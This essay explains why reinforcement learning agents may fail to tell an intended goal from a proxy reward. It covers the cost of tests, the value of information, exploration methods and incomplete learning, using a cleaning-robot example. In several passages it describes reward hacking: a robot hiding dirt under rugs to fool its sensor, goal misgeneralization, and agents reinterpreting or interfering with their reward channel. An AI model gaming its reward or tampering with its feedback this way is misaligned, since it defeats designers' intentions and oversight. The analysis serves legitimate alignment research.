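# Experimentation costs and whether learning agents identify intended goals or proxies

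## Why an agent's data can fit both the intended goal and a proxy

Reinforcement learning trains software by reward. A program acts, receives a number, and over many rounds shifts towards behaviour that has earned higher numbers. The designers mean those numbers to track something they want the program to bring about, which is the intended goal. Often the numbers have tracked something else, called a proxy, equally well. The proxy has matched the intended goal in all of the program's experience, but the two can differ. Only a case where they do differ can show which one the reward depends on, and reaching such a case tends to require some sacrifice. Whether a learning system makes that sacrifice, and how it behaves if it never does, affects whether it ends up doing what its designers meant.

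### The agent and its reward

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls the learner and decision-maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. At each step, the agent observes its situation and chooses an action, and the environment responds with a new situation and a numerical reward. The agent seeks to maximize reward over time, so a step with low reward can still be good if it leads to more reward later. A policy is the agent's strategy for choosing actions based on its observations. In current systems it is usually a neural network.

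Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrated many of their points in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with an imaginary office-cleaning robot, and a variant of that example shows the ambiguity. Suppose the robot works one shift each evening and receives a reward of 1 or 0 at the end. Its designers want a clean floor. The robot also has a dirt sensor, and so far the floor has been clean on exactly the evenings when the sensor read zero. The robot received a 1 on those evenings. The reward might come from a person who inspects the floor or directly from the sensor, and nobody has told the robot which.

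*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019) defines the "implemented reward function" as the function that takes in some information about the state of the world and outputs the number the agent observes. This feedback reaches the agent through a physical or software process called the reward channel, and the agent has to infer what goes into the channel from what comes out.

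It has at least two hypotheses to choose from:

| Evening | Reward if it depends on the floor | Reward if it depends on the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Floor clean, sensor at zero | 1 | 1 |
| Floor dirty, sensor above zero | 0 | 0 |
| Dirt under a rug, sensor at zero | 0 | 1 |
| Floor clean, smear on the sensor's lens | 1 | 0 |

All of the robot's past lies in the top two rows. The prior is the probability an agent gives each hypothesis before the evidence in question, and Bayes' rule describes how evidence should move it:

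P(floor | data) / P(sensor | data) = [P(floor) / P(sensor)] × [P(data | floor) / P(data | sensor)]

As long as every evening falls in the top two rows, the last ratio is exactly 1, so a robot that started out 70 per cent confident in the floor hypothesis is still 70 per cent confident after ten evenings or ten thousand. More data of the same kind can make the robot better at cleaning without teaching it anything about why cleaning is rewarded.

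On an evening with dirt under the rug, the two hypotheses predict different rewards. Suppose the reward channel delivers the wrong number one time in ten. A reward of 0 is then nine times as likely under the floor hypothesis as under the sensor hypothesis, so it raises the probability of the floor hypothesis from 70 per cent to about 95. A reward of 1 would instead lower it from 70 per cent to about 21. The test doesn't favour the intended goal, and if the reward really does come from the sensor, a well-run test will make the robot more confident in the proxy.

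The agent's data also fit other candidates besides these two. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the reward must be stored in computer memory before training can use it. A sufficiently informed agent could therefore reinterpret all its past rewards as coming from the value stored there, whatever the state of the floor and the sensor.

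### How proxies get in

Designers often knowingly use a proxy because measuring the intended goal would take too much time or effort. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, the designer wants to know how happy a user would be after inspecting the result closely for a few hours, but settles for checking whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

A system can also learn a proxy when it infers the reward from people's choices. A person may choose something for its own sake or for what it leads to, and the choice looks the same either way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how a standard method of reward learning fails to distinguish the two, so that the learned reward function rewards means as well as ends. A system that watched a caretaker fetch a mop every evening might come to treat fetching mops as valuable in itself.

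*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small simulation in which the score barely distinguishes removing dirt from hiding it. The world is a grid of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and a bin, and a sensor counts the cells that do not read as dirty. Osei wrote one policy that carries dirt to the bin and another that covers it with a rug, then ran both on 20 random layouts. The bin policy averaged 23.9 on the sensor and the rug policy 24.0, but on dirt disposed of they averaged 3.6 and 0.

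Osei then trained a neural network on a single layout, with the sensor reading as its reward, and it ended up with a sensor score of 23 and no disposals. This second result came from the wrong reward, not from ambiguous data. A robot in Osei's grid that investigated what was rewarded would have confirmed its proxy, because the reward really was the sensor reading.

### Tests, and what they cost

A distinguishing situation is one in which pursuing the intended goal and pursuing the proxy lead to different rewards. Skalse and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), state a closely related condition for a robot that chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy can mislead this robot exactly when the true reward and the proxy rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders. Suppose the true values of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 3. Cleaning the kitchen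 alone is then better than cleaning the other two rooms, by 3 to 2.5, but a proxy that counted rooms would reverse that order. A robot that could only choose between the attic and the kitchen would never encounter this reversal.

A test is an action or question that produces evidence about whether the reward depends on the intended goal or the proxy. For example, the robot could slide some dirt under a rug and wait for the evening's reward. This works only if the robot knows the dirt is there and sees the reward, and neither is guaranteed. Amodei and colleagues note that a robot can confirm the state of an office only through imperfect perception.

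The cost of a test is whatever the agent or the people around it give up to get the evidence. The most obvious cost is lost reward. If the number does depend on the floor, the robot loses that evening's reward of 1. Testing can also take time, because a situation that distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy may be many steps away from anything the robot would otherwise do.

Irreversible harm is more serious. Amodei and colleagues warn that a badly chosen exploratory action may destroy an agent or trap it in a state it cannot leave. In their example, a robot can experiment with mopping strategies but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Other tests require a supervisor's attention, which runs out quickly if the robot asks for feedback on everything. Prior knowledge can reduce both problems. For instance, they point out that someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy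 a book about them instead of a tiger.

Most of these costs fall due at once, while the benefit comes later in the form of better decisions. So it matters how much the agent cares about later. Its planning horizon is how far into the future it counts rewards when it chooses an action. The usual way to set one is a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward:

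total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A reward fourteen evenings away counts for about half as much as one tonight if γ is 0.95, but less than a ten-thousandth as much if γ is 0.5. At the lower value, knowledge that brings a reward only after two weeks is worth almost nothing to the robot.

Lookahead depth is the number of steps ahead an agent can work out the consequences of its actions. It is separate from how much the agent values later rewards. A robot could value next month's rewards highly and still predict only three moves ahead. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses the agent PlaNet as an illustration. PlaNet generates many candidate sequences of actions over a fixed number of steps, predicts where each would lead and estimates the reward.

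### Expensive tests and unavailable ones

Sometimes the agent has no test available because none of the actions open to it would separate the hypotheses. If someone has glued down the rugs and put the sensor's lens out of reach, the robot may never get beyond the top two rows of the table, however patient it is. Higher stakes or a longer horizon will eventually make it worth running a test that takes a lot of time or reward, but they can't make an unavailable test possible. That requires a change in what the agent can or may do.

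Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward function by observing an expert's behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, when the starting conditions and the workings of the environment are fixed, the expert's behaviour determines the reward except for two kinds of change.

One of them is potential shaping, which attaches a number Φ to every situation and adds γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward at each step. Over a long run, the additions cancel except for −Φ(starting situation), which no action can affect, so the best behaviour stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity remains "regardless of how rich the data is". The ambiguity is fairly harmless while the environment works as before, since the same behaviour is best under both rewards.

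The theorem's other exception is worrying because it allows the reward to take any value in places where the expert never goes. If a caretaker never sweeps dirt under a rug, an observer can't tell from her behavior what she would think of it. The robot with the dirt sensor has an advantage over this observer because it sees its own rewards, but it has seen none for evenings it hasn't experienced.

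In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an agent may conclude that its designers were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and that no observation can rule this interpretation out. They illustrate the argument with a box that displays a number and a camera that reads it. The argument depends on the agent being able to interfere with its own feedback.

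### Three ways the evidence can arrive

If the agent plans a test itself, it has to consider both hypotheses, give each some probability, and weigh a certain loss now against a possible gain later. A deficiency in its prior, its horizon or its lookahead can be enough to prevent the test.

Alternatively, the designers can include training situations that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. For example, they can leave dirt under rugs and smear a few lenses, then give rewards as usual. The agent doesn't have to seek out the evidence, so its horizon doesn't affect whether the evidence appears. But the designers must think of the right situations in advance, which is easy to neglect while training is going well, as with the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level.

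The agent can also ask a person. Amodei and colleagues describe a form of training in which the agent sees its reward on only a fraction of occasions and can ask to see it on those that would teach it most. A question can distinguish the hypotheses without a physical test, even when no such test is available, but answering it takes the supervisor's time. They add that an exploring agent may need answers too often, or too fast, for a human to keep up.

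### Agents that reason and policies that only behave

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposes building robots that reason roughly like the one described so far, with hypotheses and probabilities. In its example, a designer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt paths, and she leaves out lava because she hasn't thought of it. If the robot takes her function literally, it drives through lava. The paper proposes that the robot instead treat the function as evidence of what Alice wanted, given the settings she had in mind, and so allow that she might have wanted it to avoid lava.

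Most trained policies have no such explicit machinery. Bengio and colleagues contrast a chess program that searches through possible lines of play with a neural network that proposes a move instantly and whose planning is implicit in its learned behaviour. For a policy like that network, "the agent believes the sensor determines its reward" may only describe what the policy does.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts a policy's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the policy performs that task well, whether or not anything inside it represents the goal. The paper defines goal misgeneralization as the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations by an agent whose training feedback was correct. Two versions of a network can score equally well in training and behave differently afterwards. Which version training produces depends on the network's built-in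 biases and on chance, such as its random starting values. Those biases play part of the role that a prior plays for a reasoner.

The parallel has limits, because a trained policy can settle on a proxy even when its data contain enough information to rule that proxy out. In Monster Gridworld, one of the simulations by Shah and colleagues, an agent gains reward for collecting apples and loses it when monsters catch it. It can also pick up shields, which give no reward themselves. Some agents were trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and collecting shields was a good strategy. In 200-step episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which left them with fewer apples. A careful reasoner could have worked out from the training rewards that shields were only a means, but a policy that always favoured shields scored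 well in training without that inference. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost identically to agents trained on 200-step episodes.

In another, starker example, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert companion. The researchers then replaced the expert with a companion that always took a wrong order. The agent could observe its past rewards, so the first penalty gave it a test result without a separate experiment. An agent that reasoned about this result would have stopped following and started to explore. The trained agent kept following and accumulating penalties, whereas doing nothing would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1. Making tests easier to run would not have helped it, since nothing in its training had taught it to act on the results.

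## When a test is worth its cost

An agent that weighs its evidence can work out in advance whether a test is worth its cost. In the simplest case, with two hypotheses and a test that shows for certain which is true, the calculation takes a few lines of algebra.

### The break-even condition

Suppose the cleaning robot's reward can now go above 1, and the office has a storeroom that the dirt sensor doesn't cover. Every evening the robot cleans the rest of the office and earns 1, whether the reward depends on the sensor or on the whole floor. Cleaning the storeroom as well would earn it another 1 per evening, net of the extra effort, if the reward depends on the whole floor, but nothing more if it depends on the sensor. Boxes fill the storeroom, though, and the robot would lose 10 by moving them out to try it.

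The current routine therefore provides no evidence. Suppose switching to a new routine would gain g per step if a particular hypothesis is true, and let q be the probability that it is. The test costs c and shows with certainty whether the hypothesis is true, and T steps remain after it.

If the robot runs the test, there is a probability of 1 − q that it returns to its old routine, having lost c. There is a probability of q that it switches and gains g on each of the T remaining steps. On average, then, testing changes its total reward by q·g·T − c, and the test pays if

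q·g·T > c

For an agent with no end date but a discount factor γ, gains that begin on the step after the test have an expected value of q·g·(γ + γ² + γ³ + …), which equals q·g·γ/(1 − γ). The test pays if this exceeds c. Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives q·g·γ > c − c·γ, and collecting the terms in γ gives

γ > c/(c + q·g)

If the robot gives the whole-floor hypothesis a probability of 0.2 and would gain 1 per evening, the thresholds are:

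| Cost of the test | Evenings needed | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | more than 50 | above 0.98 |
| 1 | more than 5 | above 0.83 |

The two thresholds in each row are equivalent because, at a discount factor of 0.98, all future evenings together count about as much as 50 undiscounted ones.

Neither condition depends on which hypothesis is the intended goal. Under the original reward of 1 or 0, a robot that properly cleans the whole floor earns 1 whichever hypothesis is true. If the reward depends on the sensor, this robot could instead hide dirt under rugs and save some work every evening. The same calculation determines when that is worth trying. A long horizon therefore gives a robot that follows the intended goal a reason to look for a shortcut, just as it gives a robot that follows the proxy a reason to look for the intended goal.

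### Answers that change nothing, and tests that can't wait

If the same action is best under both hypotheses, g is zero and the test is worth nothing, however uncertain the agent is. If someone had bricked up the storeroom, the robot would have no reason to test until it was opened, even if it thought the two hypotheses equally likely. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, give the opening position in chess as an example. Every game starts there, so knowing its reward can't improve any move.

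Timing also matters when the cost is fixed and the time left to use the result is shrinking. With 60 evenings left, testing the storeroom is worth 12 and costs 10, for an expected net gain of 2. Each evening of delay reduces that gain by 0.2, so it reaches zero after ten evenings. With 40 evenings left, the test is worth only 8, which is less than it costs, and waiting lowers its value further. A rational robot therefore tests immediately or not at all. Krueger and colleagues reach the same conclusion for agents that incur a cost to observe their rewards, finding that the best plan is to observe for a while and then stop for good.

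An agent with a constant discount factor and no end date faces the same choice every day, so if it declines the test today, it will decline it tomorrow and may never learn the truth. It will reconsider only if something changes, such as a fall in the test's cost, a rise in the gain or evidence from elsewhere. Tests that need preparation are also different, because the agent can use the time beforehand to make them possible.

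### The value of information

The break-even condition is a special case of a more general formula. The value of information is the expected improvement in later decisions from having the evidence, before the cost of the test is subtracted. If x is the result of the test, a is a course of action and U(a) is the total reward that follows from it, then

value of information = E over x [ max over a of E(U(a) | x) ] − max over a of E(U(a))

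The last term is the value the agent can expect if it chooses the best action now. The term before it is the value the agent can expect if it sees the test result and then chooses. That term averages the value of the best action given each possible result, weighted by how likely the result is. The difference can't be negative, since the agent is free to ignore what it learns. The test is worth running if the difference exceeds c.

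To recover the earlier condition, we measure payoffs relative to the robot's present routine, so that staying with it is worth 0. Switching gains g·T with probability q and otherwise loses ℓ per step, because the robot does extra work for no reward. If switching without a test would lose on average, the best choice without a test is to stay, and the last term is 0. After a conclusive test, the robot switches with probability q, gaining g·T, and otherwise stays. The value of information is therefore q·g·T.

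The derivation applies to a robot that wouldn't switch without a test. If q were high enough to make switching worthwhile anyway, the test would be worth (1 − q)·ℓ·T, which is the wasted work it prevents.

The general formula also covers noisy tests. Suppose the result is wrong one time in ten, pointless work in the storeroom loses the robot 1 per evening, and the robot must choose a permanent routine after the test. It switches if the result favours the whole floor, so it gains 1 per evening with probability 0.2 × 0.9 and loses 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.1. The test is therefore worth 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10 per evening, compared with 0.20 for a conclusive test. At a cost of 10, the robot now needs more than 100 evenings to come out ahead, up from 50.

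To become more certain, the robot has to repeat the test, which multiplies c. If one result in ten is wrong, it needs two favourable results in a row to go from 20 per cent confidence to at least 95. If three in ten are wrong, it needs six. If people refill the storeroom after every trial, those six trials cost 60.

An agent that values tests one at a time can overlook the value of repeating them. With three results in ten wrong, one favourable result raises the robot's confidence from 20 per cent to about 37, which isn't enough to make it switch. The robot will keep its routine whatever the result, so the formula gives a single test a value of zero. Two favourable results would raise its confidence to about 58 per cent and change its decision. In *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy (2014) warn of a similar problem with the knowledge gradient, an algorithm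 that values each observation by its effect on the next decision. It may choose an inferior action in every period, even over an unlimited horizon.

### Why agents use shortcuts

Avoiding this trap means planning whole sequences of tests, including what to do after each possible result. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an exact method for doing this. The agent treats its own beliefs as part of its situation, so that a test moves it from one state of belief to another, and then solves the enlarged problem by ordinary planning. The solution balances gaining information against collecting reward as well as the agent's prior allows.

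The difficulty is that the number of belief states grows exponentially with the planning horizon, as *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes. Twenty tests with two possible results each can come out in more than a million ways. In simple problems the order of results doesn't matter and the agent can just keep counts, but this doesn't help much. For K options that each pay out or don't, Krueger and colleagues put the number of belief states over n rounds on the order of n to the power 2K. With six options and 10,000 rounds, that is a 1 followed by 48 zeros. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) approximates the exact solution by simulating a sample of possible futures. This method approaches the best policy as the number of samples goes to infinity.

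Looking only one test ahead takes much less computation, but it can pick the wrong test even when every test is conclusive. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, show this with a puzzle known as Pandora's box. A player has an open box containing 10 and may pay 1 to open either of two closed boxes, but can keep only one prize. One closed box contains 14 or nothing with equal probability. The other contains 18 with probability one fifth, and otherwise nothing. Opening the box with the possible 14 and then stopping would gain the player 1 on average after the fee, compared with 0.6 for the other box. But the player can open the remaining box if the first is empty, which makes it slightly better to start with the possible 18, for an average of 11.4 rather than 11.3.

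The Gittins index solves this puzzle by scoring each closed box independently of the others. A box's index is the sure prize that would make the player indifferent about opening it. For the box with the possible 14, the index G satisfies ½ × (14 − G) = 1, where 1 is the cost of opening the box, so G is 12. The other box has an index of 13, so the player should open it first, and should stop once the best open prize exceeds every remaining index. By the same calculation, clearing the storeroom with 60 evenings left has an index of 10, so the robot should prefer any sure improvement worth more than 10 in total. In problems with repeated rewards, the index also depends on the discount factor, and *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) uses Gittins indices to illustrate that a low discount factor justifies little exploration. But Scully and Terenin stress that the index is exactly optimal only for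 a limited class of problems. The standard puzzle assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, but learning what the reward depends on may change the value of everything the robot does.

Thompson sampling needs much less calculation. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to their current probabilities, and acts as if it were true. The robot would pick the whole-floor hypothesis on about one evening in five. If that hypothesis were certain, clearing the boxes would be worthwhile with more than 10 evenings left, so with 30 left the robot might well clear them, even though the actual break-even point is 50. With 1,000 evenings left it should clear them at once, but it would wait four evenings on average. Thompson sampling also never chooses an action whose only benefit is information. For example, the robot would not pay a technician to trace the cable behind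 its reward channel, because it always acts as if it already knew which hypothesis was true.

Exploration bonuses make an agent optimistic about options it has seldom tried. A common version scores each option by its average reward so far plus √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds played and n is the number of times the agent has tried that option. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the option and slowly grows while the agent neglects it. The agent therefore never abandons an option for good, so it avoids the lasting ignorance that a careful calculation of costs can produce. However, it may run tests that aren't worth running, because the bonus does not depend on how many rounds remain. Like an agent using Thompson sampling, it has no reason to use the technician, because even an optimistic agent expects no reward from tracing a cable.

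Russo and Van Roy designed information-directed sampling to handle purely informative actions. For each way of choosing an action, the method squares the reward the agent expects to lose compared with the best action, then divides by the information the agent expects to gain about which action is best. It picks the way of choosing that gives the smallest ratio. The method can therefore select an action that earns nothing if it reveals enough about which action is best, but gives no weight to other information. It looks only one period ahead, to approximate a longer problem that nobody can solve exactly.

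### How people and language models choose

In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) studied how people and language models gather information before acting, using a cooperative version of the game Battleship. Four ships are hidden on an 8×8 board. One player, the Captain, can either fire at a square or ask a yes-or-no question of a partner, the Spotter, who sees the whole board. The Captain has at most 15 questions and 40 shots, and asking a question doesn't use up a shot.

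The researchers recruited 42 people, who played 126 games in pairs on 18 boards. They then had three language models play 54 games each as Captain, always with GPT-5 as the Spotter. The targeting score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found. A redundant question is one whose answer the Captain could already have worked out.

| Captain | Targeting score | Questions per game | Redundant questions |
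|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.615 | 8.2 | 2.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.367 | 14.9 | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 14.1 | 14.6% |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | 8.0 | 0.2% |
| Program that asks nothing and fires at the likeliest square | 0.614 | 0 | none |

The two weaker models used nearly all their questions and did much worse than people, who asked about half as many. Llama-4-Scout tended to ask all its questions at the start, while people and GPT-5 saved some for later. But people only matched the score of a program that asked no questions and calculated where a ship was most likely to be. Since unused questions were worth nothing at the end of the game, people and GPT-5 may also have asked too few. People had to wait for answers, and the rules didn't count that time. But the instructions tied their bonus to asking thoughtful questions, so some may have asked more than they otherwise would have.

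Grand and colleagues next added a program that kept a large sample of possible boards and reweighted them after every answer, allowing for one wrong answer in ten. The program could take over any of the Captain's three jobs. When choosing a question, it picked the model's suggestion with the highest expected information gain, which is greatest when yes and no are about equally likely. When choosing a shot, it fired at the square most likely to contain a ship.

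It decided between asking and firing by comparing the chance of hitting now with the expected chance after the best question, multiplied by a discount factor of 0.95. If the best shot had a 50 per cent chance of hitting, a question had to raise the expected chance above about 53 per cent to be worth asking. This is a one-step version of the break-even calculation, with a small penalty for delay instead of a price.

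Better questions alone raised the information Llama-4-Scout gained per question from 0.24 to 0.47 bits, out of a possible 0.53, but raised its targeting score only from 0.367 to 0.393. When the program picked the shots and left the questions to the model, the score rose to 0.685. The value of information depends on choosing the best action after each result, and the model had been taking poor shots even after good answers. With the program doing all three jobs, Llama-4-Scout reached 0.764 and GPT-4o reached 0.782. Both beat people in about 82 per cent of matched games and beat GPT-5 in 67 per cent. GPT-5 did not gain significantly from help with its questions or shots, so it may already have been doing something similar.

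The program's designers could list every board that the rules allow. This gave the program a great advantage over an agent that is unsure of its goal, because nobody can list every possible explanation of what a reward depends on.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) includes an experiment in which the language model Qwen3-8B could answer a factual question from memory or look up documents first. Looking up documents multiplied its reward for a correct answer by a factor between 0.1 and 0.65. Doing so increases the expected reward if this factor times the chance of being right afterwards exceeds the chance of being right from memory. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the model looked up documents 98 per cent of the time, almost regardless of the factor. With reasoning on, it did so 61 per cent of the time but responded only weakly to the factor. When the researchers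 gave it a calibrated estimate of its chance of being right from memory, its choices followed the factor much more closely, although its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

In another experiment, a model had to read data files whose format it didn't know. It could check one feature of the format or run its code to see whether it worked, and each action carried a penalty. Ding and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning on a reward that included these penalties. When its instructions gave no estimates of the likely format, the trained model tested too much. It always checked the format before running any code, even when running the code was the way to find out with the smaller penalty. When they trained it with those estimates in its instructions, it adjusted its choices to the penalties.

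## Why proxy-driven behaviour can persist

An agent that declines a test keeps acting on its present belief, which may keep it uncertain. If the intended goal and the proxy predict the same reward for the action it takes, the reward gives it no reason to change that belief, so it takes the same action again. Economists call it incomplete learning when an agent stops gathering evidence while still uncertain or wrong, and never corrects itself. They have studied it since the 1970s, mostly through the problem of a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price.

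### A seller who learns nothing from sales

Suppose a seller offers an item to one customer per period, who either buys it or leaves. The seller knows that one of two demand curves is true and considers them equally likely. At price p, the chance of a sale is 1 − 0.15p under the first curve and 0.6 − 0.05p under the second. The expected revenue from the next customer is the price times the average of those chances, which is p(0.8 − 0.1p). It peaks at 1.6, when the price is 4.

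| Price | Chance of sale, first curve | Chance of sale, second curve | Revenue, first curve | Revenue, second curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 1.67 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.80 |

At a price of 4, both curves give a 0.4 chance of a sale. By Bayes' rule, a sale multiplies the odds between the curves by 0.4/0.4 and a refusal multiplies them by 0.6/0.6, so the odds never change and the seller keeps charging 4. If the second curve is true, the seller earns 1.6 a period for ever instead of 1.8. The seller sees no sign of the error, because four customers in ten buy the item, as expected.

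A price of 6 would help the seller tell the curves apart, but revenue would fall to 0.6 if the first curve is true. At equal odds the seller expects 1.2 per customer at that price, so each trial costs 0.4. One sale at 6 would raise the probability of the second curve to 75 per cent, and one refusal would lower it to about 44 per cent. If the seller made one trial and then kept whichever price looked best, average revenue would rise by less than 0.008 per customer, and the trial would break even only after 51 more customers.

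Smaller experiments don't avoid this problem. A price of 4.2 costs the seller only 0.004 per customer, a hundredth as much as a price of 6. But the two predicted chances differ by only 0.02, so the seller would need more than a hundred times as many customers to tell them apart equally well.

### How a belief can drift into the trap

*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) shows that a seller can become trapped without starting with exactly the belief that makes 4 the best price. The paper studies a seller who always charges the best price for the next customer and updates by Bayes' rule, so that any learning is a by-product of trying to earn. It proves that when both demand curves are straight lines and such a trap exists, the seller's belief can approach the trap but never jump over it.

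In the example above, the trap is at a 50 per cent probability for the second curve. Suppose the seller starts at 40 per cent instead. The best price is then about 3.82, where the curves make slightly different predictions, so each customer's decision provides a little evidence. As the belief rises towards 50 per cent, the price rises towards 4 and the evidence gets weaker, so the belief moves in smaller and smaller steps and never passes 50 per cent.

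The seller can therefore end up only in the trap or certain that the first curve is true. A Bayesian's final belief must, on average, equal the starting belief. The seller starts with a 40 per cent belief in the second curve, so that belief must end at 50 per cent, the trap, four times in five and at zero once in five. The seller always ends in the trap if the second curve is true, and does so two times in three if the first is true.

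Harrison and colleagues simulated a similar pair of lines 10,000 times, starting from equal odds, and measured the learning seller's loss against a seller who knows the true curve from the start. After 500 customers, the learning seller had lost as much as the informed one would earn from about 27 customers, and the loss was still growing in proportion to the number of customers. For a pair of curved demand functions, the loss levelled off at about 4 customers' worth. The seller in this second case made no more effort to learn than the first, but its best price happened to jump from 0.87 to 3.12 as its belief changed, skipping the uninformative price of 0.95.

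A cleaning robot is in a worse position than the seller in one respect. Its routine is likely to be uninformative from the start, because the two hypotheses agree about it, as they have every evening so far. The seller may reach an uninformative price only by drifting there, since two demand curves need not cross anywhere near the best price.

### What patience changes

So far, the seller has cared only about the next customer. The classic theorems concern a seller who faces an endless series of customers, discounts later revenue and fully accounts for the value of experiments.

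In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) considered a seller with a finite set of possible prices. According to Harrison and colleagues' summary, even the optimal policy does not in general guarantee that the seller eventually learns the truth.

Suppose the seller in the example can charge only 4 or 6. The seller experiments at 6, and each refusal lowers the probability the seller assigns to the second curve. Eventually that probability is so low that further trials aren't worth their cost, so the seller returns to 4 and learns nothing more. If this happens at 10 per cent, one in ten of the sellers who stop there will be wrong. Starting from equal odds, a seller for whom the second curve is true will give up on it about one time in nine. A more patient seller might persist until the probability reached 1 per cent, and would then make this mistake about one time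 in a hundred. But at any discount factor below 1, an unlucky run of refusals can still cause the error.

The problem can arise even when the seller is not limited to a few prices and can experiment with small price changes. In *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run* (McLennan, 1984), the seller can charge any price in a continuous range and knows that one of two straight demand lines is true. McLennan showed that for some pairs of lines, prices under the optimal policy settle, with positive probability, at the point where the lines cross. The result depends on discounting and does not give the optimal policy for every pair of lines.

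Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, generalised the problem to any such process, controlled over an infinite horizon with discounting. Under general conditions, the agent's beliefs converge, but not necessarily to the truth, and the optimal strategy leads to complete learning only in some cases. So a belief that has stopped changing is poor evidence that the agent has found the right answer. Aghion, Bolton, Harris and Jullien (1991), in *Optimal Learning by Experimentation*, found that the outcome depends heavily on local properties of the payoff function, such as its smoothness.

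This leaves open how much patience an agent needs to escape a trap. Loertscher and McLennan (2020) give a partial answer in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*. They allow any finite number of hypotheses and assume an action that produces the same distribution of outcomes under all of them. If an agent that ignores the future can fall into a trap around that action, then under their conditions an agent with a sufficiently small positive discount factor can too.

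Their mechanism also differs from the barrier in the seller example. Near the trap, the amount the agent learns at each step is roughly proportional to its belief's distance from the trap. If one observation halves that distance and another increases it by half, the two together leave it at three quarters of its original value. Steps towards the trap therefore outweigh steps away from it, so a belief that starts nearby is likely to converge to the trap, whichever direction it comes from.

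Loertscher and McLennan note that when the discount factor is close to 1, it is generally a mistake to choose an almost uninformative action. In McLennan's pricing example, the patient seller's best price must therefore jump from one side of the crossing point to the other as its belief changes. This jump has the same effect as the lucky jump in the simulations by Harrison and colleagues, but the seller makes it deliberately.

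These theorems may not carry over to other settings. Loertscher and McLennan expect a perfectly uninformative action to be unusual unless each observation has only two possible outcomes, such as sale or no sale. A robot that received detailed comments on its work would have more ways to notice a difference than one that received only a 1 or a 0.

### Beliefs that nobody contradicts

An agent may never test its beliefs about how other people would behave. Suppose the cleaning robot believes its supervisor would withhold the evening's reward if it opened the storeroom, when the supervisor would in fact reward it more. The robot never opens the door and the supervisor rewards its usual routine, so both see what they expect.

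Fudenberg and Levine named this situation in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993). In such an equilibrium, each player responds as well as possible to its beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens in play, but they can be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. A Nash equilibrium is stricter, since each player's strategy must be a best response to what the others would actually do. The robot and supervisor are not in a Nash equilibrium, because opening the storeroom would earn the robot more.

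Levine and Fudenberg (1993) asked when players would experiment enough to get out in a companion paper, *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium*. In their model, players meet at random to play the same game repeatedly. They update their beliefs by Bayes' rule but see only the moves in their own matches. Players also have finite lives, so there are always newcomers with something to learn. If lives are long and players are very patient, play approximates a Nash equilibrium.

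Even very patient players can keep some false beliefs. They will test what follows directly from their own departure from the usual path if the answer could be valuable enough. But some beliefs are about what a player would do after somebody else had already departed from that path. The player who could test such a belief rarely gets to move at that point, so the answer is worth little to them, and the superstition can last indefinitely without affecting ordinary play.

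### Priors that rule out the test

Patience also fails if the agent thinks experimenting might be disastrous. In the storeroom example, a cost of 10 and a 0.2 chance of gaining 1 per evening made the test worthwhile with more than 50 evenings left. Now suppose the robot also gives some probability h to the hypothesis that moving the boxes will end all its rewards for good. It currently earns 1 per evening, so over T evenings the expected net gain is

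0.2T − hT − 10

If h is 0.1, the robot needs more than 100 evenings. If h is 0.2 or more, no number of evenings is enough, because the feared loss grows with the horizon at least as fast as the hoped-for gain. The robot's routine also gives it no evidence against the fear.

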